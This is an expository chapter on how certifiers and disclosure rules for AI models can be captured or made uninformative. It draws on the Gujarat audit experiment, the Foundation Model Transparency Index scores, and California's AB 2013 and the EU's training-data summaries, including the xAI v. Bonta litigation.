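The best evidence on how to fix a captured certifier comes from an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, the state's most polluting factories had been required to hire a private auditor to measure their emissions three times a year. The rules were strict on paper. Audit teams needed qualified staff and had to renew their approval every two years, a plant could use the same audit firm for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could revoke an auditor's approval for false reports.

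The plants nevertheless chose and paid their auditors, and they paid too little to cover proper measurements. The average audit price was about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480), but proper measurements at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees. Many auditors were evidently not taking all the readings they reported.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system on 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly chose 233 plants for the new system and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

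- the researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random;
- a central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work;
- engineering colleges repeated 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks (the researchers call these back-checks);
- in the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter only 35,000.

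Near the end of the experiment, the colleges also back-checked plants under the old system. Auditors had reported that 93% of these plants met the limit for particulates (soot and dust), and that 73% of the plants were just below it, at 75% to 100% of the limit. The back-checks found only 19% in that range and 59% over the limit. Across all pollutants, the Gujarat auditors had falsely reported 29% of readings as compliant. Irish home energy ratings also bunch at their thresholds, but nobody knows how much of that bunching is honest.

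The new system cut these false reports by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported higher pollution at the plants in the new one, so the improvement did not come merely from hiring more honest auditors. Auditors under the new system still placed 39% of particulate readings just below the limit, while back-checks found 14% there.

The plants also polluted less, with emissions falling by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary from J-PAL, a research network to which Duflo and her coauthors belong, gives the drop as 28%. Most of the reduction was in water pollution at the dirtiest plants. These plants had been so far above the limits that the share of readings within them barely rose. The size of the effect also depends on a few extreme readings at plants under the old system. Capping the top 1% of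 readings roughly halves the estimated effect, although Duflo and colleagues give good reasons to think those readings were genuine.

Plants had reason to respond because Gujarat's regulator punishes the worst polluters. In the year before the experiment, it cut off water or electricity to about one plant in ten. More truthful audits would probably have changed little if nobody had acted on them.

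The experiment tested all four parts together, so it cannot show which mattered most. There is some evidence for the bonus, since auditors' reported pollution levels jumped when it began. But Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on each other. An auditor on a fixed fee could still take a bribe if nobody repeated the readings, and even with back-checks, a reputation for leniency could still bring in business if plants chose their auditors. In 2015, Gujarat adopted random assignment statewide, using software to choose auditors so that officials cannot. Plants still pay their auditors, but at a fixed price.

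### Telling the causes apart

An inflated grade can result from capture, grade shopping, gaming by those being graded, or an honest mistake, and the remedies differ. Gujarat's random assignment of auditors would not have corrected the staffing figures that nursing homes made up, because the homes had not hired CMS as their auditor. CMS just didn't know the true numbers. Payroll records would help there, but not with a bond issuer that hides an unfavorable rating.

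The best way to detect capture is to repeat a random sample of the certifier's work and see whether its errors favor the paying client. To detect shopping, a regulator needs the grades that sellers obtained but never published. To detect gaming, it can check whether the graded organizations' own reports improve while independent records do not.

Honest errors are harder to recognize. After the financial crisis, the president of S&P said that the agency's historical data and assumptions had led it to underestimate the losses. That could be true, and a model built in good faith can err in the same direction for every product. But Bolton and colleagues cite a study of structured products in which the agencies often adjusted their models' results before assigning a rating, usually upwards, which a faulty model cannot explain.

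More than one cause can operate at once. When the Energy Star program certified a gas-powered alarm clock, for instance, the applicant had lied and the program had failed to read the application.

### Why an honest certifier may reveal little

In 1999, the economist Alessandro Lizzeri showed that a monopoly certifier that never lies can still earn the most from a certificate that contains no information. Suppose again that models worth 90, 60 and 30 to buyers are equally common, and that each developer knows which it has. If the certifier reveals exact values, it can charge 30. The developers of the two better models pay, but the third doesn't because it would gain nothing, so the certifier collects 60 from every three developers.

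Now suppose it certifies everyone who pays, and buyers assume any uncertified model is worth 30. Certified models sell for the average, 60. Each of the three developers will pay 30 for certification because it raises a model's price from 30 to 60, so the certifier collects 90. Buyers learn nothing about which models are better, even though the certifier has made no false statements.

This result depends on developers knowing their models' quality. *Certification Design with Common Values* (Asseyer and Weksler, 2024) instead assumes that sellers learn their product's quality only by paying for a test, and that better products cost more to supply. Under these assumptions, the certifier offers a precise test but prices it so that only some sellers take it.

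The same three values illustrate why. Suppose the models cost 60, 40 and 20 to supply, and there are 210 developers. If all of them take an exact test, buyers infer that any model without a published result is worth 30. A developer that skipped the test would not sell at that price, because its expected cost is 40. To each developer, the test is therefore worth 20, the average difference between a model's value and its cost.

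If only 180 developers take the test, 60 of them get the worst result and don't disclose it. Buyers can't distinguish these 60 from the 30 developers that never took the test, and the unlabelled models are worth 40 on average. A bad result now does less harm, so developers will pay about 23.30 for the test. The certifier collects 4,200 in both cases but runs 30 fewer tests in the second.

In this theory, a regulator who wants buyers to be as well informed as possible should choose a less detailed certificate that merges the lowest grades. A poor result then hurts the seller less, all sellers take the test at a lower price, and buyers learn more overall. Asseyer and Weksler point out that 96% of dishwashers sold in the United States have the Energy Star, which has only a few grades, while only about half of American municipal bonds have a credit rating, which can take about 20 values. This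 comparison fits the theory but is weak evidence for it, since dishwashers and bonds differ in many other ways.

Sellers may not want an accurate certificate either. If an accurate certifier shows that two products are equally good, their makers can compete only on price. A certifier that makes random mistakes will sometimes make one product look better, and its maker can charge more. Shapiro and Vu (2025), in *Noisy Certification in a Duopolistic Setting with Loss-Averse Buyers*, ran such markets in a laboratory. Sellers earned more when certification was inaccurate, especially if their products were of similar quality. In their theory, this happens only if buyers particularly dislike being disappointed. Developers of closely matched AI models may have a similar reason to tolerate a vague label.

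### Who would check the certifiers of AI models

Fairly Trained already certifies one part of training provenance. Its certificates go to developers of generative AI whose training data is licensed, in the public domain, under a suitable open license or their own property. Its Licensed Model Certification also applies this requirement to any model the developer builds on and any model that generated its synthetic data. A license from a record company or image library counts as consent, even if the individual artists never agreed.

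To be certified by Fairly Trained, a developer applies, sends a written submission and answers any further questions. A company with more than $10 million in annual revenue pays $500 for the review, and another $6,000 a year if it passes. Fairly Trained re-evaluates each certificate every year.

| | Who chooses the certifier | Who pays | Who repeats its work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corporate bond ratings | The issuer, in part | The issuer | Nobody, though later defaults expose some errors |
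| Gujarat, old system | The plant | The plant, at a negotiated price | Almost nobody |
| Gujarat, experiment | Researchers, at random | A central fund, at a fixed rate | Engineering colleges, for 20% of readings |
| Fairly Trained | The developer | The developer, mostly after passing | Nobody, in its published process |

Fairly Trained's incentives are closer to a rating agency's than to those of the reformed auditors, because more than 90% of what a large company pays in its first year depends on passing. The sums are small, however, and a certifier with many customers loses little by refusing one. It would lose much more if musicians and authors stopped trusting the certificate. The process gives outsiders no way to check whether Fairly Trained has been lenient, though nothing here suggests that it has.

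The certificate also relies on developers' honesty after they receive it. Fairly Trained expects developers to report any change in their practices that would disqualify them, and reserves the right to withdraw a certificate if it learns new information. A developer that secretly added pirated books would have little reason to report itself. *AI Certification*, a review of certification programs for AI, warns that a certificate can fail because the certified organization never really puts the program into practice, or because the program doesn't achieve its goals even when organizations comply. The first danger is greater for Fairly Trained, because its goal is to identify developers that had consent for their data, and any developer that follows its rules had consent. Fairly Trained does not claim that the certificate measures reliability.

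From 2028, Illinois will require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models. It is the first state to do so, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Requiring auditors to be independent is not much of a safeguard by itself. Gujarat's old auditors were separate firms with qualified staff, and a state regulator could punish them for lying. Illinois audits will have the same weakness as Gujarat's old ones if a developer can choose its auditor, negotiate the fee and decide whether to rehire the firm.

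A small market would make grade inflation worse. In Bolton and colleagues' model, an agency inflates grades more for a client that brings it more business, and they cite evidence that large issuers of structured products received more favorable ratings. Only a few companies train frontier models, so one of them could provide a large part of an auditor's income. Assigning auditors at random would help less than in Gujarat, where dozens of audit firms took part, because few auditors have the skills or the security arrangements to examine a frontier model. Auditors could still receive a fixed fee from a common fund, and a second team could still back-check their work by repeating part of the audit without warning.

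A back-check of a training record would mostly mean re-examining documents. A second reviewer could draw 200 items at random from the training data and ask for the license to each. If 5% of the data were unlicensed, the chance that the sample would contain none of it is less than one in 20,000. To check a claim about physicians, the reviewer could draw names from the payment records and look up their medical licenses. This works only if the reviewer draws the sample, and from the files that the developer actually used in training. A developer that prepared a clean set of files for the auditor would pass, as a nursing home does when it knows the inspection date.

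## The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Buyers can use a training record only if the developer publishes one. The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores prominent companies out of 100 on how much they publish about their foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as chatbots. Researchers from Stanford, Princeton and other universities have issued three editions since 2023. The third came out in December 2025, and no newer one seems to have appeared by early December 2026.

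### How a company earns a point

The index consists of 100 yes-or-no indicators. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) groups them into 34 "upstream" indicators about what went into the model, 30 about the model and its release, and 36 about how people use it and how the company oversees that use. Every indicator counts equally, so naming the base model counts no more than publishing a change log.

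The researchers contacted 23 companies in spring 2025. Seven filled in a report on their main model. The researchers compiled reports for six others from public documents, with help from an AI agent that searched the companies' websites. The other ten, including Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia, have no score. They declined or did not reply, and one said its team was too busy.

Two researchers scored each answer separately and agreed 89% of the time. The companies then saw their scores and could clarify or add to their answers, which raised the average by almost ten points. The scorers judge whether an answer is specific and complete, but they do not audit the training behind it.

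Twelve upstream indicators cover how the developer acquired its data, for example from public datasets, its own users, licensed collections or other models. Three of the twelve concern the people who write or rate examples, and require the developer to name the main suppliers of this work, publish the instructions it gave them, and describe the workers' conditions. Other indicators cover which models the new one derives from, its stages of training, and which abilities the developer aimed for in tuning.

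A developer earns the point on workers' conditions by disclosing the workers' pay, any country where at least a quarter of them live, and any labor protections, or by saying it doesn't know. It doesn't have to disclose the workers' qualifications for any of the three indicators, so it could satisfy them all without revealing whether doctors or students rated its medical answers.

The indicator on model dependencies requires the developer to name every model from which its own is directly derived and the method used, such as tuning or distillation, or to state that there is none. The *IBM Transparency Report* from Stanford CRFM, which houses the index, gives IBM the point for saying that it trained its Granite model from scratch. IBM also generated training data with models from Mistral and Microsoft, which is a form of distillation. It named those models under a separate indicator on synthetic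 data, but a buyer who read only the answer on dependencies would not learn that IBM had trained Granite partly on data from other companies' models.

OpenAI earned one of the 34 upstream points, for naming its web crawler and explaining how websites can block it. According to Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, the company wrote that it trained its o3 model on public internet data, data from partners, and material from users, trainers and researchers. The scorers found this description too unclear to earn a point. It would also fit many other developers' models, so it would not help a buyer choose between them.

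### The scores

| Company | 2024 score | 2025 score | Data acquisition (of 12) | Data properties (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 64 | 95 | 12 | 5 |
| Writer | 56 | 72 | 7 | 2 |
| AI21 Labs | 75 | 66 | 11 | 0 |
| Anthropic | 51 | 46 | 3 | 0 |
| Google | 47 | 41 | 4 | 0 |
| Amazon | 41 | 39 | 2 | 0 |
| OpenAI | 49 | 35 | 1 | 0 |
| DeepSeek | – | 32 | 2 | 1 |
| Meta | 60 | 31 | 4 | 1 |
| Alibaba | – | 26 | 2 | 1 |
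| Mistral | 55 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Midjourney | – | 14 | 0 | 0 |
| xAI | – | 14 | 0 | 0 |

IBM's 95 is the highest score in the index's history. Training data is still one of the subjects companies disclose least about. Five indicators cover the data's size, languages and subjects, whether any outsider has access to it, and whether others could reassemble it. Eight of the 13 companies earned no points on these indicators. Only IBM named the sources of its licensed data, although journalists have reported many licensing deals by other developers.

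### How much of the decline was real

The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to just under 41 in 2025, but the two figures are not directly comparable because only nine of the 100 indicators stayed the same and 55 were new. The researchers also made some of the old ones stricter. For example, a company could previously earn a point by saying that its language model could generate text, but now it has to list the abilities it specifically trained the model to have.

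The index also scored a different set of companies in 2025. The nine companies in both editions averaged 55 in 2024 and 49 in 2025. The five that appeared only in 2024 averaged about 63, while the four newcomers averaged under 22. Most of the 17-point fall therefore comes from scoring different companies.

Part of the remaining fall may come from who wrote the reports. Anthropic and Mistral wrote their own in 2024 but not in 2025, and a company that writes its own report can reveal facts that outsiders would never find. The seven companies that wrote their own reports in both years averaged 56 in 2024 and 54 in 2025. Five of the seven scored lower, and the average would have fallen further if IBM had not gained 31 points.

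Better evidence of a real decline comes from companies that stopped publishing particular facts. AI21 Labs reported in 2024 that its training data contained 1.2 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), but gave no figure for its 2025 model. Stanford CRFM's *IBM* (2024), a report from the earlier edition, shows that the requirements for the point for disclosing data size hardly changed. OpenAI named Microsoft as its supplier of computing power in 2024 but named no supplier in 2025. Meta published a technical report for Llama 2 but not for Llama 4. Mistral's loss of the point for releasing its weights differs from these cases because its 2024 entry was a model that anyone could download and its 2025 entry was not.

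Companies also became less willing to take part. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that 30% of the companies contacted agreed to submit reports, down from 74% the year before. Wan and colleagues published the 2025 edition in a journal in 2026, so scores cited with the later date are the 2025 scores.

### Why developers stay silent

Buyers don't seem to assume the worst of developers that publish nothing. If they did, all but the worst developers would publish their training records, and that hasn't happened. OpenAI disclosed almost nothing about its training data, yet in late 2025 it was the world's most valuable private company. The unravelling argument should apply better to test results, and 12 of the 13 companies did publish some. But only two released the code and prompts that outsiders would need to repeat the tests.

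Developers most often cite trade secrets as their reason for withholding information. For each of 27 indicators, Anthropic said it was protecting "competitive advantages and intellectual property". Google argued that competitors could work out its methods by combining its computing figures with details of the model's design and data. It also warned that attackers could use information about its training data to plant harmful examples.

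This explanation has some support, since developers reveal the least about training computing power for the models that probably used the most. But DeepSeek, a leading Chinese developer, published its hardware and training time and still competes. In *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*, Ritchie (December 2026) urged developers to publish how much computing power they used to train each model, noting that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had both recently called for openness. The companies already know this number, so the work of collecting it can't be stopping them.

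Stanford University (2025) attributes the differences between companies mainly to how much each chooses to prioritize transparency, not to industry-wide incentives. The wide range of scores shows that disclosure is possible, but companies can also face different incentives. IBM estimates that its 8-billion-parameter Granite model cost about $10 million to build, so a rival would probably gain less from copying it than from copying a leading model. IBM also uses openness to attract customers. In IBM Research's *How IBM Granite became a leader in responsible AI*, a company researcher describes the pitch as "Here is how the sausage is made". OpenAI might lose more and gain less from the same level of disclosure.

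Copyright suits give developers another reason to withhold information. In 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a suit brought by authors, and a list of training sources could help other copyright holders decide whether to sue. No company mentions lawsuits in the explanations that Wan and colleagues report, but a company worried about them probably wouldn't say so. The threat of lawsuits does little to explain why OpenAI stopped naming its computing supplier, or why companies won't name the sources they have licensed. Confidentiality clauses don't fully explain the missing licenses either, because a company generally gets the index's point if it says a contract forbids disclosure.

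Developers may also stay silent because they lose few customers by doing so. The four companies that sell mainly to businesses averaged 68, while the seven that sell to both businesses and consumers averaged 30. Wan and colleagues suggest that business customers ask for more assurance because they take on some of the model's risks when they build products with it. This is plausible, but Amazon, one of the four, scored only 39. One company declined to take part, saying that this kind of transparency didn't suit companies focused on business customers.

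The economists Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin tested in a laboratory how people interpret silence. One player saw a secret number from 1 to 5 and could show it to a second player or withhold it, but could not lie. The second player guessed the number and earned more for a closer guess, while the first earned more for a higher guess. If unravelling had occurred, everyone with a number above 1 would have shown it. But players often withheld low numbers, and the second players guessed too high when they saw nothing. Those who withheld numbers predicted these guesses fairly accurately, so they had good reason to stay silent.

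The guessers became more skeptical when they learned the true number after each round. Buyers of AI models rarely get such feedback about what an unpublished training record contained.

In another experiment by the same economists, players had to report the truth but could make their reports as complicated as they liked. They chose complicated reports more than half the time, and readers made systematic mistakes. A developer required to publish its training record could similarly obscure the important parts by making the record complicated.

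### What a high score says about a model

Wan and colleagues describe the index as a measure of companies' transparency, and contrast it with tests that measure models. They don't claim that it measures how good or safe a model is. Stanford HAI, where the index began, gives several reasons why transparency matters in *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, including that it helps consumers understand a model's limitations. For that, the information only has to be available; models with higher scores don't need to have fewer limitations.

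The ranking would be a poor guide to capability. Wan and colleagues included Anthropic and xAI because both were at the technical frontier, but Anthropic scored 46 and xAI 14, far below IBM, whose model is much smaller. Companies don't earn points directly for safe behavior either. IBM earned a point for publishing results between 0.81 and 0.87 on a safety test where higher is better, and would have earned the same point with much worse results.

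A high score could still be indirect evidence of care, since a company that can list its data sources has at least kept track of them. But 13 companies with one model each are too few to test this.

The index could also be vulnerable to some of the pressures that inflate other grades. The Stanford center that houses it has partnerships with Google and IBM, and one of its authors took a job at Google after the team finalized the scores. Wan and colleagues disclose these ties and state that the industry partnerships did not affect the results. Readers can partly check that claim because the center publishes the companies' answers with the scorers' reasons. IBM modeled almost all of its answers on the researchers' examples, which still led it to publish more, although in many tests this would be a sign of gaming.

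In *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience*, Allison-Hope and Wallace (2026) ask whom AI companies' disclosures are for and what decisions they should inform. Wallace works for Partnership on AI, which publishes recommendations on disclosure, and Allison-Hope consults for it. Their question applies to the index because it combines information for very different readers into one score. A hospital choosing a model has little use for the indicators on water consumption or the developer's organization chart. It would benefit more from knowing how much the training data overlapped with the tests behind the developer's published results, but none of the 13 companies earned the point for disclosing this.

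## Training-data disclosure laws in California and the European Union

Few developers publish a full training record by choice, so two governments have begun to require at least a summary. California's Assembly Bill 2013 (AB 2013) took effect on January 1, 2026. The European Union's AI Act has imposed a similar duty on developers of new general-purpose models since August 2, 2025.

According to Jones Day's *California Bill Will Require Disclosures About Data Used in Training AI Models* (2025), an analysis for the state assembly said AB 2013 was meant to help consumers compare competing systems and decide how much confidence to place in them. The EU summary is mainly for people with legal rights over the data. The European Commission's *General FAQ* mentions copyright holders first, then rights such as data protection and consumer protection. It is therefore fairer to judge AB 2013 as a quality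 signal than to judge the EU summary as one.

### Who has to publish in California, and what

AB 2013 applies to anyone, including government agencies, who designs, codes, produces or substantially modifies a generative AI system for the public. It covers free and paid systems released since the start of 2022. The law has no minimum company size and no general exemption for models with downloadable weights (Popular AI, 2026, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*). It exempts systems used only for security or for operating aircraft, and military systems available only to federal bodies. A hospital's medical staff don't count as members of the public under the law's definitions (Public.Law, *Civil Code section 3110*), so a hospital that builds an assistant for its own doctors apparently doesn't have to publish anything.

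The developer must post a "high-level summary" of its datasets on its website. Public.Law's *Civil Code section 3111* lists 12 subjects the summary must cover, but Parker, a lawyer at Crowell & Moring, points out that the law doesn't define "high-level". A developer could take the term to mean a paragraph on each dataset or one paragraph on all of them.

Developers must provide a new summary before each release or update that materially changes what a system does or how well it performs, including through retraining or tuning. The law can also cover a firm that tunes another company's model, as Foley & Lardner's *I Build Generative AI Technology* explains. But the summary covers data "used by the developer", so such a firm can apparently describe its own tuning data and leave out the base model's training data.

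The 12 subjects don't include the name of the base model or a description of the people who rated the model's answers. Developers must disclose whether they used synthetic data, but not whose model generated it, so a developer could probably comply in full without revealing that it had distilled a rival's model.

AB 2013 sets no penalties of its own. An assembly committee's analysis, which Popular AI cites, identified California's Unfair Competition Law as a likely means of enforcement. The state's Department of Justice has requested money from that law's fund to monitor developers and enforce the requirement.

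### What OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI posted

OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* is one short page for all the company's systems.

| What the law requires | What OpenAI wrote |
|---|---|
| Sources or owners of the datasets | Public data, data from partners, data from users, trainers and researchers, and synthetic data |
| How the data serves the system's purpose | It helps the systems "better understand human language and the world" |
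| Number of data points, which may be a range | Trillions of tokens |
| Types of data points | Text, images, audio and audiovisual content |
| Whether any data has copyright, trademark or patent protection | Some may have copyright protection, and some is in the public domain |
| Whether the developer bought or licensed data | Nothing beyond the mention of partners |
| Whether the data includes personal information | Some may |
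| Whether it includes aggregate consumer information | Some may |
| Any cleaning or processing, and its purpose | "A variety of techniques" to improve performance and accuracy |
| When the developer collected the data | From about 2018, and still continuing |
| When it first used the datasets | 2021 |
| Whether it used synthetic data | Yes |

OpenAI addresses nearly every subject, but most of its answers would also fit any other large developer. Because one page covers every system, users also can't tell how the data for GPT-6 Astra differs from the data for an older model.

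The assembly intended users to compare developers, but the entries on dataset size can mislead them. OpenAI reports trillions of tokens. Anthropic wrote that it trains its Claude models on "billions of tokens of text data, images, and multimedia content", according to Johnston, in *Why is Anthropic’s training data disclosure AI-generated?*. A user who took both answers at face value would conclude that OpenAI had used about a thousand times as much data, which is very unlikely. Johnston notes that Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens in 2024, and thinks "billions" is too low by a factor of at least 10,000. Even with accurate totals, the user wouldn't know which model makes fewer mistakes.

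The entries on data sources are too similar to help buyers tell developers apart. Anthropic lists public internet content and data obtained from third parties through commercial arrangements. xAI, the maker of the chatbot Grok, also lists public internet data and third-party material. The law firm Goodwin (2026) expects many other developers to model their statements on OpenAI's and Anthropic's. If they do, careful and careless developers will publish much the same statements, and reading them should not change a buyer's estimate of either.

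Johnston argues that Anthropic's statement falls short of the law's minimum, even though it is longer than OpenAI's and xAI's. Anthropic refers readers to each model's technical report for the dates when it collected public data, but the report on Claude Opus 4.7 doesn't give them. Anthropic also doesn't mention the printed books it bought and scanned, unless it counts them as third-party data. This is one critic's reading, and the law is too new for courts to have settled how much detail it requires.

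Both companies also rely heavily on the word "may". Nobody can disprove a statement such as "our data may include personal information", whatever the data contains. Such wording protects the developer but gives the user no new information.

### xAI v. Bonta

xAI, which now calls itself SpaceXAI, sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, on December 29, 2025, Goodwin reports. That was three days before the law took effect. xAI claims that California is forcing it to speak about how it builds Grok, which would violate the First Amendment. It also argues that making it reveal trade secrets would be an unconstitutional taking of its property, and that the law is too vague.

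The trade-secret argument is plausible for a detailed list of sources. xAI told the appeals court that even a partial account could reveal to rivals what data to collect. But developers have published nothing so specific. The Institute for Law & AI says a company that invented a better rule for filtering data could disclose that it filters its data without revealing the rule. California also says xAI hasn't identified a single trade secret it would have to publish.

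xAI and California disagree about how strictly a court should review the law on free-speech grounds. xAI wants strict scrutiny, which would require California to show that the requirement serves a compelling interest and is tightly fitted to it. California argues that the summaries are factual disclosures about a product and so deserve a less demanding test. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), a page about its brief in the case, supports California's position.

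California also argues that the summaries help people compare systems and work out where a model's biases or limitations might come from. This is hard to reconcile with its answer on trade secrets, because allowing more general summaries protects xAI's secrets better but lets people learn less about Grok's limitations.

Judge Jesus Bernal denied xAI a preliminary injunction on March 4, 2026, so California's law stays in force while the case continues. He treated the disclosures as probably commercial speech and applied an intermediate test. He criticized xAI's "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026). But he found that xAI had shown "a distinct possibility of prevailing on the merits", as MLex's *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law* (2026) reports. That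 wasn't enough for an injunction, which required xAI to show that it was likely to win.

xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit and called the decision "flawed from top to bottom", according to Moreno (2026), in *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*. The court heard arguments on November 18, 2026, and Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. As of November 28, the court had not ruled. It is deciding only whether to block the law temporarily, but Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that legal experts worry about a broad ruling that would endanger other transparency laws too.

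The argument most relevant to quality came from a group of AI researchers and two organizations that filed a brief supporting California. They warned that undisclosed data can conceal "benchmark contamination", according to MLex's *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency Law* (2026). A benchmark is contaminated if the questions in this standard test were also in the training data. This is a good reason for buyers to care about training data, but a weaker argument for AB 2013, because the law doesn't require developers to disclose such overlap.

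### The EU's public summary

The AI Act requires a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content used for training, and every provider must use the template the Commission issued in July 2025. The required detail varies by source, partly to protect trade secrets. Providers must name large public datasets, their web crawlers, and any model on the market that generated their synthetic data. For scraped websites, the Commission expects providers to list the top 10% of domains. It expects small and medium-sized companies to list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer.

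Providers can withhold a lot. They report the amount of data in one of three broad bands, and they can describe private datasets in general terms unless the datasets are publicly known. The template has no field for the names of companies that licensed data to them.

OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) and xAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026) show how two leading developers completed the template.

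| Entry | GPT-6 Astra | Grok 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of text | More than 10 trillion tokens | More than 10 trillion tokens |
| Large public datasets | Common Crawl, an archive of web pages | None by name |
| Commercial licenses from rights holders | "Other", with a note on partnerships | Yes, for text and images |
| Most relevant domains crawled | Types of website, no names | Types of website, no names |
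| Trained on conversations with the model itself | No | Yes |
| Models that generated synthetic data | GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, plus unnamed internal and third-party models | Grok, plus unnamed internal models |

Both companies describe the languages in their data as "Multilingual, with strong English coverage and substantial representation across EU official languages". Their lists of website types are also nearly identical, and both include "region-specific portals".

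The answers that differ are more useful. OpenAI disclosed that it trained GPT-6 Astra partly on the output of other companies' models, which AB 2013 would not have required it to disclose, but it didn't name those models. OpenAI also gave different dates in its two disclosures. In the EU summary, it gave its crawling period as roughly March 2013 to May 2026, but in California it wrote that it began collecting data in about 2018. Both dates could be right if someone else collected the older pages, but OpenAI doesn't explain the difference.

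The size bands are too wide to separate most models. Maynard's *What Grok 4.5's New EU Disclosure Adds to the Training-Data Record* compared 11 summaries and found Google's Gemini 3 Pro in the same top band for text as SmolLM3, an open model with only three billion parameters. The types of source varied more. The Swiss model Apertus used only public datasets, and the image model Bria 3.2 used only licensed pictures.

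A company that modifies a model enough to become the provider of a new one needs to summarize only the data used for the modification. The Commission also wants the summary to refer clearly to the original model and its summary. This gives buyers some information about lineage, which California's law does not, but it helps them trace the original's training data only if the original has a summary. Providers of models released in the EU before the duty began have until August 2, 2027, to publish one. A provider that trains a model further on new data must update its summary every six months, or sooner if the new data makes a material difference.

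Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to fine noncompliant providers up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The AI Act also lets the Commission demand documents from providers, so the Commission can compare a summary with a company's internal records, which no buyer can do.

### How good the EU summaries are

Large developers mostly waited for enforcement. Open Future complained in *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025) that OpenAI, Google and Mistral had all released models without a meaningful summary since the duty began. In January 2026, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz found only four summaries, all from smaller developers, and a similar document for Microsoft's Phi-4 (*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, 2026).

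Blankvoort and colleagues assessed all five documents on 242 points, such as whether the provider gave its name and whether a description was clear. Each point earned full, half or no credit, and important points carried more weight. Apertus did best, with 93% for transparency and 97% for usefulness to people trying to exercise their rights. Microsoft's Phi-4 got 33% and 25%. Where the template asks whether the developer used public data, Microsoft wrote that it "follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information". The researchers weren't sure whether Microsoft meant the document as its official summary.

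One person assigned these scores and a second checked them with the first, so the lack of disagreement is not strong evidence that the scoring was reliable. A developer that truthfully says it did not use a type of data can get full marks for transparency in that part, which favors models with simple training data. The researchers graded the summaries without comparing them with the training data.

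Blankvoort and Pandit's laboratory in Dublin, the AI Accountability Lab, continued the work in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026). The lab reported in August that no provider had named the specific websites it crawled, although the template has a field for domain names. Most providers that used Common Crawl didn't disclose which version, so nobody could look up which pages it contained.

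The AI Accountability Lab had found 80 summaries and graded 64 of them by early December 2026, according to its *GPAI Training Transparency*. New models account for some of the growth since January. The prospect of fines probably helped too, but it seems to have increased the number of summaries more than their detail. GPT-6 Astra's summary got a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness, and those for Anthropic's Claude models got similar grades. Small developers of open models got most of the highest grades.

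The laboratory also lists 46 models that, according to its preliminary analysis, need a summary but don't seem to have one. Four are Granite models from IBM and two are from Writer, the companies that came first and second in the 2025 transparency index. IBM has published more about its training data than almost anyone, so a missing summary is poor evidence that a developer has something to hide. The laboratory may also have overlooked some summaries, since it found many of the others only after a long search.

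### Who gets something from these laws

Copyright holders get less information than the EU intended. A newspaper could use a list of domains to check whether a developer had crawled its site, but it can't tell from a phrase like "general-interest sites". The Commission could correct this by enforcing the existing template. Enforcement alone wouldn't fix the problem in California, because the state's law doesn't require developers to list individual works or websites. An illustrator may get a dataset's name and collection period to investigate, as Popular AI notes, but only if the developer chooses to be that specific.

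The laws do more for privacy. According to the two companies' EU summaries, xAI trained Grok 4.5 on conversations with Grok, and OpenAI may use conversations from ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex. Both companies mention ways to opt out. This information is useful to users, but it doesn't help them judge whether either model's answers are right.

The most informative disclosure about quality may be one that SpeakLeash, the Polish group behind the Bielik model, made in an optional comments field. It described the legal and administrative texts from Poland and the EU in its training data, as well as Wikipedia pages in Silesian and Kashubian. A Polish law office could reasonably decide from this that Bielik was worth testing, but it would still have to run the test, because a model trained on Polish law can get that law wrong.

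Neither law requires developers to disclose much about the people who tune a model. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI wrote that it had worked with "experienced professionals" to create examples of office work, but did not say how many there were or what jobs they held. In 2025, it had voluntarily disclosed much more about the mental health experts who helped to tune ChatGPT.

To help consumers decide how far to trust a model, California could amend AB 2013 to require developers to report whether they had checked their training data for questions from the tests whose scores they advertise, and what they found. The researchers' brief suggests that this would be more useful than most of the 12 items the law already covers. A buyer who learned that a model had been trained on a fifth of the questions would know to discount its score.

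## Cursor's Composer 2 and the push to label Chinese models

California's training-data law doesn't require a developer to name the base model it started from. In March 2026, the maker of Cursor, a popular programming tool, launched Composer 2 without naming its base model, and customers learned what it was only because an outsider went looking. By November, two congressional committees and the Trump administration were considering ways to make American companies disclose their use of Chinese models.

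### An identifier in Cursor's traffic

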